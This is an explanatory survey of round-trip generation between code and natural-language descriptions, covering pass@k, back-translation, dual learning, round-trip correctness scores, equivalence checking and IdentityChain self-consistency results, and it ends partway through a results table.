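# Round-trip generation between code and natural-language descriptions: testing model consistency and making training data

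## Describing code and writing code from descriptions

Large language models learn to continue text, and programs are text, so one model can both write a program from a description in ordinary language (code generation) and describe an existing program (code summarization). Round-trip generation combines the two tasks. One model, the describer, describes a piece of code. The same model or another, the regenerator, then writes code from that description alone, and an equivalence check tests whether the two programs do the same thing. The round trip can also start and end with a description. Researchers use round trips to test whether models preserve a program's meaning, and they use the resulting descriptions and programs as training data.

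A description can be a summary, a specification, an instruction or a docstring, the documentation string that a Python programmer may put at the start of a function. Docstrings are easy to collect in bulk. In *A parallel corpus of Python functions and documentation strings*, Miceli Barone and Sennrich (2017) extracted 150,370 functions with their docstrings from public GitHub repositories. The median docstring had 16 tokens (words or fragments of words) and the median function body had 40, so a docstring usually has to leave out some of the code's detail.

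### Scoring the two directions

Code is easier to study than prose because researchers can run it. A unit test calls a function on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. Before tests became the norm, researchers mostly scored generated code with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed that BLEU is a poor guide to whether code is correct, because the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily on the problems they plotted.

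They reported pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. They estimated it by drawing n = 200 programs per problem, counting the number c that passed, and averaging 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) over the problems. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the probability that k programs picked at random from the n all fail. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, and pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves with its first program.

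The result depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and higher values give more varied output. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred, since variety only helps when the model has multiple attempts.

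Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are two common kinds of further training in this field. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a particular kind. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 159 GB of Python to make Codex, and pass@1 on their problems rose from near 0% to 28.8%. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-reward outputs more likely.

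Those problems form HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python tasks, each with a function signature (the function's name and inputs), a docstring and on average 7.7 tests. It is usually paired with MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced. Crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge wrote MBPP's 974 tasks, most with a one-sentence description and all with three tests. Both benchmarks are old and easy. In 2024, *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, by Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, already called them introductory-level and listed an open model with a pass@1 of 75.6% on HumanEval. They still matter here because much of the research on round trips relies on them.

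No comparable test exists for descriptions. When Chen and colleagues trained a version of Codex to write docstrings from code, they had to grade 1,640 of them by hand, accepting only those that specified the function uniquely and accurately. At the same temperature, 20.3% of the docstrings passed, compared with 32.2% of the programs from the matching code-writing model. The most common faults were leaving out an important detail, such as rounding to two decimal places, and inventing a task from the function's name while ignoring its body. A large part of the round trip's appeal is that it avoids this hand-grading, because code generated from a description can be tested automatically.

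Chen and colleagues tried a primitive form of this. To choose among several programs written for one docstring, they picked the one from which their docstring-writing model was most likely to generate that docstring. This worked better than choosing at random but worse than picking the program with the highest average token log-probability under the code-writing model.

### One description, many programs

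The two directions look like opposites, but they are not exact inverses. Suppose a programmer wants the middle value of a list and wants it to be an actual member of the list, so that for lists of even length the function returns the lower of the two middle values:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[(len(ordered) - 1) // 2]
```

For [1, 2, 3, 4] this function returns 2. A describer may well summarize it as "returns the median". A regenerator that receives only those words will probably write the textbook version, which averages the two middle values and returns 2.5. Python's *statistics* module provides both versions. For [1, 3, 5, 7], `median` returns 4.0 and `median_low` returns 3. The two agree on every odd-length list and on even-length lists whose middle values are equal, so a test suite containing only such lists would not distinguish them.

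"Returns the median" is too vague to identify the first function, because it fits several programs. Adding "taking the lower middle value when the length is even" would rule out averaging, but it wouldn't specify what happens with an empty list, where the function above stops with an index error and `median_low` raises a `StatisticsError`. One program also fits many descriptions. "Sorts the list and returns the item at position (n − 1) // 2, counting from zero" is accurate and detailed enough to rebuild the code, but a reader might not notice that it describes a median.

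Human descriptions have the same problem. Austin and colleagues told their crowdworkers to write descriptions that a person could turn into code without asking questions, but some, such as "count the number of squares in a rectangle", didn't meet that standard. They edited and verified 426 of the problems by hand. On 100 problems that appear in both the original and edited sets, the share their largest model solved rose from 63% to 79%, with no change to the model. The editing also repaired odd function signatures and mismatched tests, so not all of that gain comes from better wording.

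### Compression and translation

The round trip comes partly from property-based testing, a software testing method in which a programmer states a rule that must hold between a program's inputs and outputs, then checks it on as many inputs as desired. A common rule for a pair of opposite operations is that doing one and then the other restores the original. For example, compressing and then decompressing a file must return the same file. The tester never has to work out what the compressed file should look like. Allamanis and colleagues applied this property to language models and based their round-trip correctness score on it. The analogy is loose in one respect, because lossless compression keeps every bit by design, while a short description leaves out detail, as the median example shows.

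The other root is machine translation. Neural translation systems learn from parallel text (sentences paired with their translations), which is much scarcer than text in a single language. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) found a simple way to use the extra single-language text. To improve an English-to-German system, they took German sentences that had no English counterpart, ran them through a German-to-English system, and added the resulting pairs to the training data. They called this back-translation. Builders of older phrase-based systems had done the same thing, but it mainly helped those systems adapt to a new subject area, whereas neural systems benefited more broadly.

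Adding 3.6 million back-translated sentences to 4.2 million real pairs raised BLEU for English to German by 2.8 to 3.4 points. Pairing the extra German sentences with an empty placeholder gained a single system only about half a point, so much of the gain came from the synthetic English. The synthetic English did not have to be very good. When Sennrich and colleagues produced it with German-to-English systems that differed by 6 BLEU points, the final English-to-German systems differed by only 0.6 to 0.7 points. A likely reason is that only the input side of each pair is synthetic, so the system still learns to produce German that people wrote, even when the English contains errors. Burlot and Yvon's systematic comparison, *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), later confirmed that back-translation is very effective.

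Sennrich was also among the first to apply back-translation to code. Miceli Barone and Sennrich had collected functions with docstrings and another 161,630 without them. They trained a model to write docstrings, used it on the undocumented functions, and trained a code generator on the real and synthetic pairs together. BLEU on the test set rose from 10.24 to 10.90, which is a small gain, and BLEU is a weak measure for code. Current pipelines for making training pairs from code still use a model to write the missing descriptions.

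### Dual learning for code

Back-translation uses a model of one translation direction to make training data for the other. In *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, Xia, He and colleagues (2016) trained both directions together. Their system translated a sentence into the other language, and the reward for that translation depended almost entirely on the probability that the reverse model assigned to the original sentence when translating back. Reinforcement learning then updated both models. Starting from a tenth of the usual 12 million sentence pairs, the system scored 27.50 BLEU from French to English, compared with 27.49 for an ordinary system trained on all the pairs and 23.24 for back-translation starting from the same tenth. The intuition is that translating a sentence and then translating it back should recover the original, but Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2020) noted in *Dual Learning*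 that theoretical understanding of why this works remained very limited.

A different version of the idea needs no loop at all. It comes from Xia, Qin and colleagues (2017), in *Dual Supervised Learning*, and Wei, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Code Generation as a Dual Task of Code Summarization*, applied it to code. It rests on an identity from probability theory. The chance of meeting a particular program together with a particular description can be worked out from either end:

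P(code) · P(text | code) = P(text) · P(code | text)

A summarization model estimates P(text | code), and a generation model estimates P(code | text). Two perfect models would satisfy the equality for every code-text pair, but training two models separately does not enforce it.

As an invented example, suppose that one function in a thousand is the lower-median function and that half of its descriptions read "returns the median". P(code) × P(text | code) is then 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. If one description in a hundred reads "returns the median", P(code | text) has to be 0.05 for P(text) × P(code | text) to match. A generation model that assigns it 0.5 is overconfident by a factor of ten. Wei and colleagues penalize the mismatch by taking the logarithm of each product and squaring the difference, which here gives about 5.3. They add this penalty, with a small weight, to the ordinary training loss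 of both models. Training can reduce it by lowering P(code | text) or by raising P(text | code), so an error in one model also affects the training of the other. P(code) and P(text) come from separate language models that stay fixed.

The equality can hold even if a round trip fails. In the example, it holds exactly when the generator produces the lower-median function from "returns the median" one time in twenty. Descriptions are ambiguous, and the equality requires only that the two models agree on how ambiguous they are. Xia and colleagues describe it as a necessary condition for optimal models, but it is not sufficient, because two bad models can meet it if their errors happen to balance.

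Wei and colleagues added a second penalty, on attention weights, which determine how much each input token contributes to each output token. The penalty grows as the weights for summarization and generation diverge. For example, if summarization links the word "find" in a comment to `find` in the code, generation should too. They first trained small recurrent networks for the two tasks separately on Java and Python functions from GitHub, then trained them together under both penalties.

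| Task and measure | Language | Trained separately | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, BLEU | Java | 41.01 | 42.39 |
| Summarization, BLEU | Python | 20.47 | 21.80 |
| Generation, BLEU | Java | 10.86 | 17.17 |
| Generation, BLEU | Python | 10.43 | 12.09 |
| Generation, share of code that parses | Java | 19.6% | 27.4% |
| Generation, share of code that parses | Python | 41.8% | 51.9% |

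Every figure improved, and generation gained more than summarization. But the models were weak by later standards. Even after joint training, nearly half of the Python output and almost three quarters of the Java output was not valid code, and the team used BLEU because hardly any output was exactly right. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the equality. On the Python data, the probability penalty fell only from 129.1 to 125.9, so the two models were barely more consistent in that sense, while the attention penalty fell by more than half. For summarization, either penalty alone brought most of the improvement. Xia and colleagues had seen something similar in English-to-French translation, where BLEU rose by two points while the penalty fell by only 5%.

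In *Leveraging Code Generation to Improve Code Retrieval and Summarization via Dual Learning* (2020), Ye, Xie and colleagues applied the same coupling to code search, the task of finding an existing snippet that answers a query. They trained summarization, generation and retrieval together on question titles and code from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, then had the system rank 50 candidate snippets for each query. They measured the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right snippet always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For the database language SQL, adding the generation task raised it from 0.548 to 0.583, and the dual penalty added only 0.002 more. For Python, the generation task added 0.006 and the penalty added 0.022. The penalty also improved summaries in both languages.

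These results are hard to interpret because the penalty printed in the paper has exponentials where Wei and colleagues have logarithms, and the printed expression is generally not zero when the equality holds. If the experiments used the penalty as printed, they tested a different constraint. Neither team passed a generated summary to the code generator to see what program it would produce.

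## Round-trip correctness as a score

In 2024, Allamanis and colleagues gave the generated description to a code generator, ran tests on the resulting program, and averaged the outcomes into a score called round-trip correctness (RTC). RTC requires only code and a way to check it, such as the tests that well-kept software projects usually include, whereas IdentityChain, a round-trip test from 2023, starts from human-written descriptions.

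### The formula

Call the original code x, the describer D and the regenerator R. Both models choose their words partly at random, so D can describe the same code in different ways and R can write different programs from the same description. RTC is the average result over both sources of chance:

RTC(x) = E_{y∼D(x)} [ E_{x′∼R(y)} [ sim(x′, x) ] ]

Here y is a description of x, x′ is a program that R writes from y, and sim is the equivalence check, which scores how well x′ matches x. E is the expected value. The inner E averages over the programs R might write from one description, and the outer E averages over the descriptions D might write. If sim returns 1 when x′ passes all the unit tests and 0 otherwise, RTC is the probability that a round trip from x produces a program that passes them all.

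In practice, researchers estimate this from a small number m of descriptions and n programs for each description:

RTC(x) ≈ (1 / mn) · ΣΣ sim(x′, x)

Allamanis and colleagues generated three descriptions of each piece of code and one program from each description, so a single piece of code can only score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The score for a benchmark is the mean over all its pieces of code. They set the describer's temperature to 0.8 so that the three descriptions would differ, and the regenerator's to 0.1 so that it would generate the most likely code. When they ran the HumanEval experiment ten times, the standard deviation of the score was 1.11 percentage points.

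A high RTC does not show that the descriptions were any use. A regenerator that sees a function called `is_palindrome` can probably fill in the body without help. Allamanis and colleagues therefore also measured forward lift. They replaced the description with an uninformative text ε, "TODO: Implement.", and subtracted the score that the regenerator reached with that:

lift(x) = RTC(x) − E_{x′∼R(ε)} [ sim(x′, x) ]

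A positive lift means the descriptions helped, while a negative one means the regenerator did better without them, perhaps because they were confusing. A lift near zero is ambiguous. The descriptions may contain nothing useful, or the code may be so obvious from its surroundings that no description could help. The code may also be too hard for the regenerator with any description, in which case both terms are close to zero.

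### From a source file to a score

The main version of the test is SynthesisRTC. The describer receives a source file with one region marked and describes that region in at most 128 characters. The researchers then replace the region with a TODO comment containing the description. The regenerator receives the edited file and writes code to fill the gap. The round trip succeeds only if all the tests pass. Every model gets the same three worked examples in its prompt.

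The length limit forces the describer to condense and keeps wordy models from gaining an advantage. It also leaves little room to copy the code into the description, although the shortest regions would fit.

The same model describes the code and regenerates it from the description. Two different models could do this, but then a model that writes code well could score badly because the other model's descriptions were poor. Using a single model avoids this problem and rewards models that are good at both tasks. However, it also makes the two skills hard to separate, since a low RTC can come from bad descriptions or bad programming, and forward lift only partly distinguishes them.

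### A worked example

The function `unique_in_window`, from the Python library more-itertools, goes through a sequence and returns each item that has not appeared among the last n. It keeps those n items in a queue called `window` and their counts in a dictionary called `counts`. Allamanis and colleagues removed the region of code that runs once the window is full. It looks up the oldest item and lowers its count by one, or deletes the count if it was 1. Gemini Pro, the larger of the two Gemini models in the study, wrote three descriptions of this region and one program from each.

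The first description gives the steps correctly but omits the condition that the window must be full, so the regenerated code removes the oldest item on every pass through the loop. The program crashes on the first pass because the window is still empty.

The second description includes the condition and says to "discard the oldest element", so the regenerated code removes the item from the window, whereas the original only reads it. The tests still pass because `window` is a fixed-length queue that drops its oldest item anyway when the next one arrives, which leaves both versions in the same state at the end of each iteration.

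The third description is wrong. It reduces the region to a single assignment with an odd calculation of a position in the window. The regenerated code does the same calculation, which divides by the window's length and therefore by zero on the first pass.

One of the three round trips succeeded, so RTC = (0 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1/3. Allamanis and colleagues picked this example by hand because it shows common errors. They often saw descriptions that left out an important part of the logic. The first two descriptions are 150 and 136 characters long as printed, so the 128-character limit was apparently not strict here.

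The example doesn't include a baseline, so suppose the regenerator writes ten programs from "TODO: Implement." and one passes. The baseline is then 0.10, and the lift is 0.33 − 0.10 = 0.23. If six had passed, the lift would be 0.33 − 0.60 = −0.27, meaning the descriptions lowered the pass rate. With only three descriptions, the lift for a single region is very noisy, so it is informative mainly when averaged over many regions.

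### Results on HumanEval and ARCADE

Allamanis and colleagues ran RTC on HumanEval to see whether it agrees with established measures. They removed each docstring, had the model describe the body of the reference solution, and had it write the body again from that description. All seven models date from 2023 and early 2024. The last column of the table, RTC minus lift, is the share of problems the model solved with no description.

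| Model | pass@1 | RTC | Forward lift | Without a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | −0.2 | 8.5% |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3% | 10.6% | 3.3 | 7.3% |
| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6% | 18.3% | 9.8 | 8.5% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 3.7 | 15.2% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 31.7% | 20.7 | 11.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 19.6 | 15.2% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 30.4 | 9.8% |

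The correlation between RTC and pass@1 is 0.96, but RTC is much lower for every model. One reason is that HumanEval's own docstrings contain example inputs and outputs, which the describer was not told to include. Another is that the describer makes mistakes.

The last column has little to do with how good a model is. DeepSeekCoder solved fewer problems without a description than Gemini Nano 2, a small model for phones, so nearly all of its lead in RTC came from the descriptions. The RTC scores of PaLM 2-S* and Gemini Nano 2 differ by only 0.6 points, which is well within the noise. But RTC alone doesn't show that Gemini Nano 2 reached 15.2 of its 18.9 points without any description, compared with 8.5 of 18.3 for PaLM 2-S*.

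The team repeated the comparison on ARCADE, a set of data-analysis questions in Jupyter notebooks, where each question can build on earlier ones. RTC ranged from 2.7% to 15.1% across the same seven models, and its correlation with pass@1 was again 0.96. They didn't compute lift, because a model given the notebook without the next question has no information about what to calculate.

### What a correlation over seven models can carry

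The correlation of 0.96 is based on only seven models. For seven independent cases, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.99. The true relationship is very likely strong, but it could be considerably weaker than 0.96. The models are also not independent, since three are versions of PaLM 2 and two are versions of Gemini.

Allamanis and colleagues also reported rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models. They listed Spearman correlations of 0.90 for HumanEval and 0.81 for ARCADE, but those values match a different measure, Kendall's tau. The Spearman correlations for their published scores are 0.96 and 0.93. The two rankings differ in the order of only one pair of models on HumanEval and two pairs on ARCADE.

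Bigger models tend to be better at everything, so two unrelated abilities can correlate simply because both grow with size. Allamanis and colleagues answered this objection by pointing out that RTC and pass@1 rank three PaLM 2 models with the same number of parameters in the same order. This is some evidence against the objection, but two unrelated scores would rank three models in the same order by chance one time in six.

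Some correlation between the two measures is also built in, because the second half of a HumanEval round trip is almost the same task as HumanEval, with the same problems, the same tests and a shorter description. The models range from 19.5% to 75.6% on pass@1, so almost any reasonable measure of coding skill would put the best of them above the worst. The result supports using RTC to rank models roughly when they differ a lot. It is weaker evidence that RTC can separate models of similar strength, or that it ranks models correctly on code for which no human-made benchmark exists.

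### Fifty-eight projects

Most software doesn't look like HumanEval's short, self-contained exercises, which is why RTC was invented. Allamanis and colleagues collected 77 open-source Python projects whose tests all passed and sampled regions of one or more consecutive statements, between 32 and 384 characters long. They deleted each region, reran the tests, and discarded the region if the results stayed the same, since that meant no test depended on it. This removed about 40% of the regions. They then sampled 100 regions from each project and dropped projects that had fewer than 80. They report a final set of 5,961 regions from 58 projects, although 100 regions from each would total only 5,800. The models saw at most 1,024 characters of surrounding code.

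RTC varied widely from project to project for both models that Allamanis and colleagues tested, Gemini Nano 2 and Gemini Pro. It was very high for TheAlgorithms, a collection of algorithms written for teaching, and lowest for jedi, a library that analyzes Python code for autocompletion. The two models mostly scored low on the same projects, with a correlation of 0.75. The average lift was 7.0 points for Gemini Nano 2 and 21.5 for Gemini Pro, higher than on HumanEval. Allamanis and colleagues suggest that lift is lower on HumanEval because its function names reveal a lot about what the code does.

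They conclude that narrow benchmarks miss much of the variation between kinds of software. The spread is good evidence for that, but factors other than a project's subject may also contribute to it. Models have probably seen many copies of textbook algorithms in training. Some projects also have more thorough tests than others, and a lax test suite raises RTC by letting wrong programs through. With about 100 regions per project, each score has a standard error of up to 5 points, so small differences between projects mean little.

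### Round trips for edits

The second version of the test, EditingRTC, applies the same idea to changes in code. The describer describes the change between an old and a new version of a snippet. The regenerator then has to produce the new version from the old version and the description. Allamanis and colleagues used 1,000 examples from CodeReviewer, a set of review comments from GitHub paired with the code changes that followed. They had no tests for these snippets, so they required an exact match with the real new version.

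Gemini Nano 2 had an RTC of 5.2% and Gemini Pro 12.9%. The lifts were 4.8 and 12.4 points, so the regenerator hardly ever made the right change when the only instruction was "Edit." With BLEU as the similarity measure, the scores were 72.3% and 73.7%. Those scores are nearly useless because an edit leaves most of a snippet unchanged, so a model that returns the old version also scores well. Exact match is biased toward short code. Gemini Nano 2's outputs averaged 303 characters for the examples with at least one match and 454 for the rest.

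One example shows why the team did not trust the human comments as a standard. The change replaced "localhost" with 127.0.0.1, but the reviewer's comment asked the programmer to check whether another program had finished. Gemini Pro's three descriptions of the change all produced the exact new version when turned back into code. A conventional evaluation would still have rated them as terrible, because their average BLEU against the comment was below 2 out of 100.

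On average, though, the human comments were more useful than the models' own descriptions. When the regenerator used them, exact match rose to 11.7% for Gemini Nano 2 and 19.4% for Gemini Pro. The comparison isn't quite even, because the describer ran at a temperature of 1.0, and a lower temperature might have produced better descriptions.

### Deciding whether two programs do the same thing

RTC depends heavily on its equivalence check. *EquiBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well models judge equivalence, uses the standard definition, under which two programs are equivalent if they produce identical outputs for all possible inputs. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, because it could then also determine whether any program P eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. It would only need to compare a function that returns 0 with one that runs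 P and then returns 0, since the two are equivalent exactly when P stops. Rice's theorem extends this impossibility to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. Any practical check will therefore accept some wrong programs, reject some correct ones or leave some cases undecided.

Wrong programs pass unit tests that miss the inputs that matter, such as even-length lists for the lower-median function from the previous section. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often this happens. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder, to speed up or simplify benchmark programs without changing what the programs do. They used differential fuzzing, which generates inputs automatically (here 2,000 per function), runs the original and rewritten programs on each one,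 and looks for any difference.

Of 3,538 rewritten programs, 933 were not equivalent to the original, and 202 of those (about 22%) still passed the benchmark's own tests. If all the equivalent programs also passed, about 7% of the passing programs were wrong. APPS let through about the same share of non-equivalent programs as MBPP, even though it has 21 tests per problem and MBPP has three. The rate may be different for round trips, since a program written from a description usually differs more from the original than a rewritten program does. Fuzzing, which only runs more tests, can show that two programs differ but not that they are equivalent.

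Exact match has the opposite fault. It never accepts a wrong program, but it rejects a correct one if even a variable name has changed. Text overlap can make both errors. Replacing `(len(ordered) - 1) // 2` with `len(ordered) // 2` in the lower-median function changes only a few characters, but the function then returns the upper middle value. A call to `statistics.median_low` looks nothing like the original but gives the same result for every non-empty list. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) had already found that measures which compare code without running it mostly do poorly on such pairs, where similar code behaves differently or different-looking code behaves the same.

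Comparing program graphs aims to reflect behavior more closely than comparing text does, without running the programs. *CSSG* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turns each program into a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges show which values an operation uses and which conditions decide whether it runs. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one graph into the other, divides by the combined number of nodes and edges in both graphs, and subtracts the result from 1. Renaming a variable or reordering independent statements should change this score less than it changes BLEU.

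They tested it on solutions to programming-competition problems by comparing a correct solution with another correct one and with an incorrect one. A good measure should give the correct pair a higher score. Across C++, Python and Java, the difference between the two groups averaged 0.16 standard deviations for their graph measure and 0.04 for BLEU. The graph measure did best, but its difference is still tiny. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen correct pair would outscore a randomly chosen incorrect pair only about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Regenerated code might be easier to judge than independently written solutions, because it tends to resemble the original more. *BatCoder* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the graph measure to score the similarity of round trips in training.

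### A model as the judge

Another option is to let a language model decide. Sharma (2024), in *Patched RTC*, did this to extend round trips to tasks such as fixing bugs and reviewing changes, where the answer may be prose and tests may not exist. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a request.
2. It sees the request and its answer, and writes a new request that should be enough to recreate the answer.
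3. It answers the new request without seeing the old one.
4. It rates the similarity of the two answers from 0 to 1, and the original answer passes if the rating is above a threshold, such as 0.8.

Sharma compared five models' pass rates on Patched RTC with their scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult requests, and found a correlation of 0.81. With only five models, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The two measures differed most for GPT-4o, which had the highest Arena-Hard-Auto score of the five (79.2) but a Patched RTC pass rate of only 44.2%, compared with 76.6% for an older GPT-4 model.

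A second experiment used Semgrep, a program that scans code for known security flaws, to check whether the model had fixed each of 106 vulnerabilities. The model fixed 55.2% of them in answers that passed Patched RTC and 42.1% in answers that failed. Those percentages correspond to 48 of 87 and 8 of 19, so two more fixes in the second group would have removed most of the gap. Sharma acknowledges that the method does not strictly measure correctness and describes it as a test of whether a model can consistently reproduce its own output. In the vulnerability experiment, 83.5% of the answers passed, but the model fixed only 52.8% of the vulnerabilities.

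Model judges can also be swayed by superficial changes to code. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that changes that leave a program's behavior alone affected the verdicts of every judge model in the study. *SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) found that newer models still have trouble judging descriptions. It used 84 pairs of summaries for which two people had agreed on which summary described a function more correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the better summary a higher score in 51% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 60%. A round trip agreed with the people in 96% of the pairs, even though it regenerated the code with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared it with the original by fuzzing. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the two people were the paper's authors and a judge got no credit for giving both summaries the same score, but it is large and favors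 running code over asking a model for its opinion.

When programs are small, current models can support a verdict of equivalence with an argument. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus-5.5, on 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two simple languages with unfamiliar rules. When the models argued in ordinary prose, each reached the right verdict on at least 66% of the pairs. Since every pair was equivalent, this doesn't measure how often the models would accept a wrong program. A right verdict could also rest on a bad argument. In one case, Opus-5.5 correctly called two versions of a graphics loop equivalent but wrongly claimed that two variables matched at a point where they can differ.

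Wang and colleagues then asked for proofs that software could check step by step. The checker accepted between 36% and 94% of the proofs, depending on the model. When the models could see the errors it reported and revise their proofs, overall acceptance rose from 56.4% to 80%, and the two strongest models exceeded 97%. This does not contradict Turing, because a proof for one pair of programs does not provide a procedure for all pairs. A valid proof covers every input, which no test suite can do. Using such proofs in round trips through real projects would require a checker that implements the rules of the project's language, and full Python is much more complicated than the two languages in the study.

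### Scores for newer models

There seem to be no published SynthesisRTC or EditingRTC scores for models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is the correctness score in Dristi and Dwyer's study of code summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrites a Python function from its summary, signature and imports, and the score is the share of fuzzed inputs on which the new function and the original agree. Dristi and Dwyer scored summaries by 11 models, using 500 functions from four benchmarks. Summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.88, those by Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.87, and those by Phi-3.5 Mini, a 2024 model with only 3.8 billion parameters, averaged 0.82.

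These numbers are not comparable to DeepSeekCoder's 40.2%. The newer score gives partial credit. A function that returns the textbook median agrees with one that returns the lower median on every list of odd length, so it could earn about half a point where a good test suite would give it nothing. The summaries also had no 128-character limit, and there is no baseline to show how much the function's name and signature revealed.

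The regenerator is also the same for every describer, so the score compares descriptions rather than whole round trips. Allamanis and colleagues avoided mixing models because one model's descriptions might confuse another. Dristi and Dwyer tested how much the regenerator mattered by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and then with OLMo-32B. Individual scores moved by 0.04 and 0.06 on average, and the ranking of the summaries stayed much the same, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.88. The confusion therefore seems limited with capable regenerators, but these shifts in score are not negligible next to the gap of 0.06 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-3.5 Mini.

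RoundTripCodeEval, from *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026), has a similar name but doesn't use descriptions. Models must work out by themselves what a compression algorithm would output and then recover the input. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) reports results for round trips through whole files, with Gemini 3.5 Flash in both roles. On four of the eleven files in its main comparison, the regenerated code passed none of the original tests.

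## Self-consistency and how it differs from accuracy

RTC starts from code that already passes its tests, so it doesn't show what a model does with its own mistakes. Min, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Accuracy*, started one step earlier, from a human-written description. In their test, IdentityChain, a model writes a program from that description, describes its own program, writes a new program from its own description, and so on:

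d₀ → p₀ → d₁ → p₁ → d₂ → p₂ → …

Here d₀ is the human description, and the model produces everything else. At each step it sees only the previous text or program. The model is self-consistent on d₀ if p₀ and everything after it have the same meaning. It is strongly self-consistent if p₀ also does what d₀ asks. (Researchers also use the name "self-consistency" for an unrelated method that takes a majority vote among several answers.)

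Accuracy depends only on the first arrow and self-consistency only on the later ones, so a model can have either without the other. Suppose d₀ asks for the middle value of a list, or the lower of the two middle values if the length is even:

| p₀ returns, for even lengths | d₁ | p₁ returns, for even lengths | Accurate | Self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the lower middle value | "returns the median, or the lower middle value for even lengths" | the lower middle value | yes | yes |
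| the lower middle value | "returns the median" | the average | yes | no |
| the average | "returns the median" | the average | no | yes |
| the upper middle value | "returns the median" | the average | no | no |

Three of the rows have the same vague description, "returns the median". The round trip still succeeds in the third because the model had mistakenly written the textbook version, and that description produces the textbook version again. Common mistakes can therefore pass a round-trip test more easily than unusual but correct code.

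An extreme case is a model that answers every description with a program that returns 0. A test that compares only programs would give it a perfect self-consistency score, even if its descriptions were gibberish, because all its programs are identical. Strong self-consistency rules this model out, except on the rare problem where 0 is always the right answer. Forward lift would also detect it, because the model writes the same program with or without a description.

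Min and colleagues call a model useless if it is self-consistent but inaccurate, and untrustworthy if it is accurate but not self-consistent. The second judgment is more debatable. They take inconsistency as a sign that the model doesn't understand the meaning that code and text share, but "returns the median" is a normal description for a programmer to write, and a model could write it while fully understanding the code.

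### How IdentityChain works

The starting descriptions come from 163 HumanEvalPlus problems and 257 verified MBPP problems. HumanEvalPlus is a version of HumanEval with more tests, averaging 16.5 per problem in the edition used here. Min and colleagues left out one HumanEval problem because they used it as the worked example in their prompts.

After the model wrote the first program, the function's name was replaced with "func". In one case, GPT-3.5 had written a program that contradicted the function's name. When it described the program with the original name visible, it ignored the code and described what the name suggested, as Codex had sometimes done in 2021. It described the code correctly once the name was hidden.

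To compare two programs, IdentityChain runs both on every test input and calculates the Test Output Match (TOM) score, which is the share of inputs on which their outputs match. An error counts as an output. The TOM score is stricter than checking whether both programs pass or fail the same tests. If the right answer is 2 and the two programs return 2.5 and 3, both fail the test even though they behave differently.

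The team checked TOM against human judgments of whether GPT-3.5's descriptions matched its programs. TOM had a moderate correlation of 0.46 with these judgments, compared with 0.29 for matching passes and failures and 0.18 for CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code. TOM's correlation may be only moderate partly because the judges rejected any description containing a wrong example output, even if the rest was correct.

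The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so the same input should always give the same output. If p₂ is identical to p₁, or d₂ to d₁, the chain has reached a fixed point and will repeat itself, so IdentityChain stops early. Otherwise it continues for five round trips.

### Results for models from 2023 and early 2024

The abstract mentions eleven models, but the results cover thirteen. In the table, SC1 is the share of problems on which a model stayed self-consistent for one round trip, and SC5 is the share for five. SSC5 is the share on which it was strongly self-consistent for five round trips. All figures are for HumanEvalPlus.

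| Model | pass@1 | SC1 | SC5 | SSC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 81.0% | 81.0% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 84.0% | 76.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8% | 56.4% | 50.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 54.6% | 44.2% | 27.6% | 20.2% |
| Code Llama 13B | 35.6% | 17.8% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
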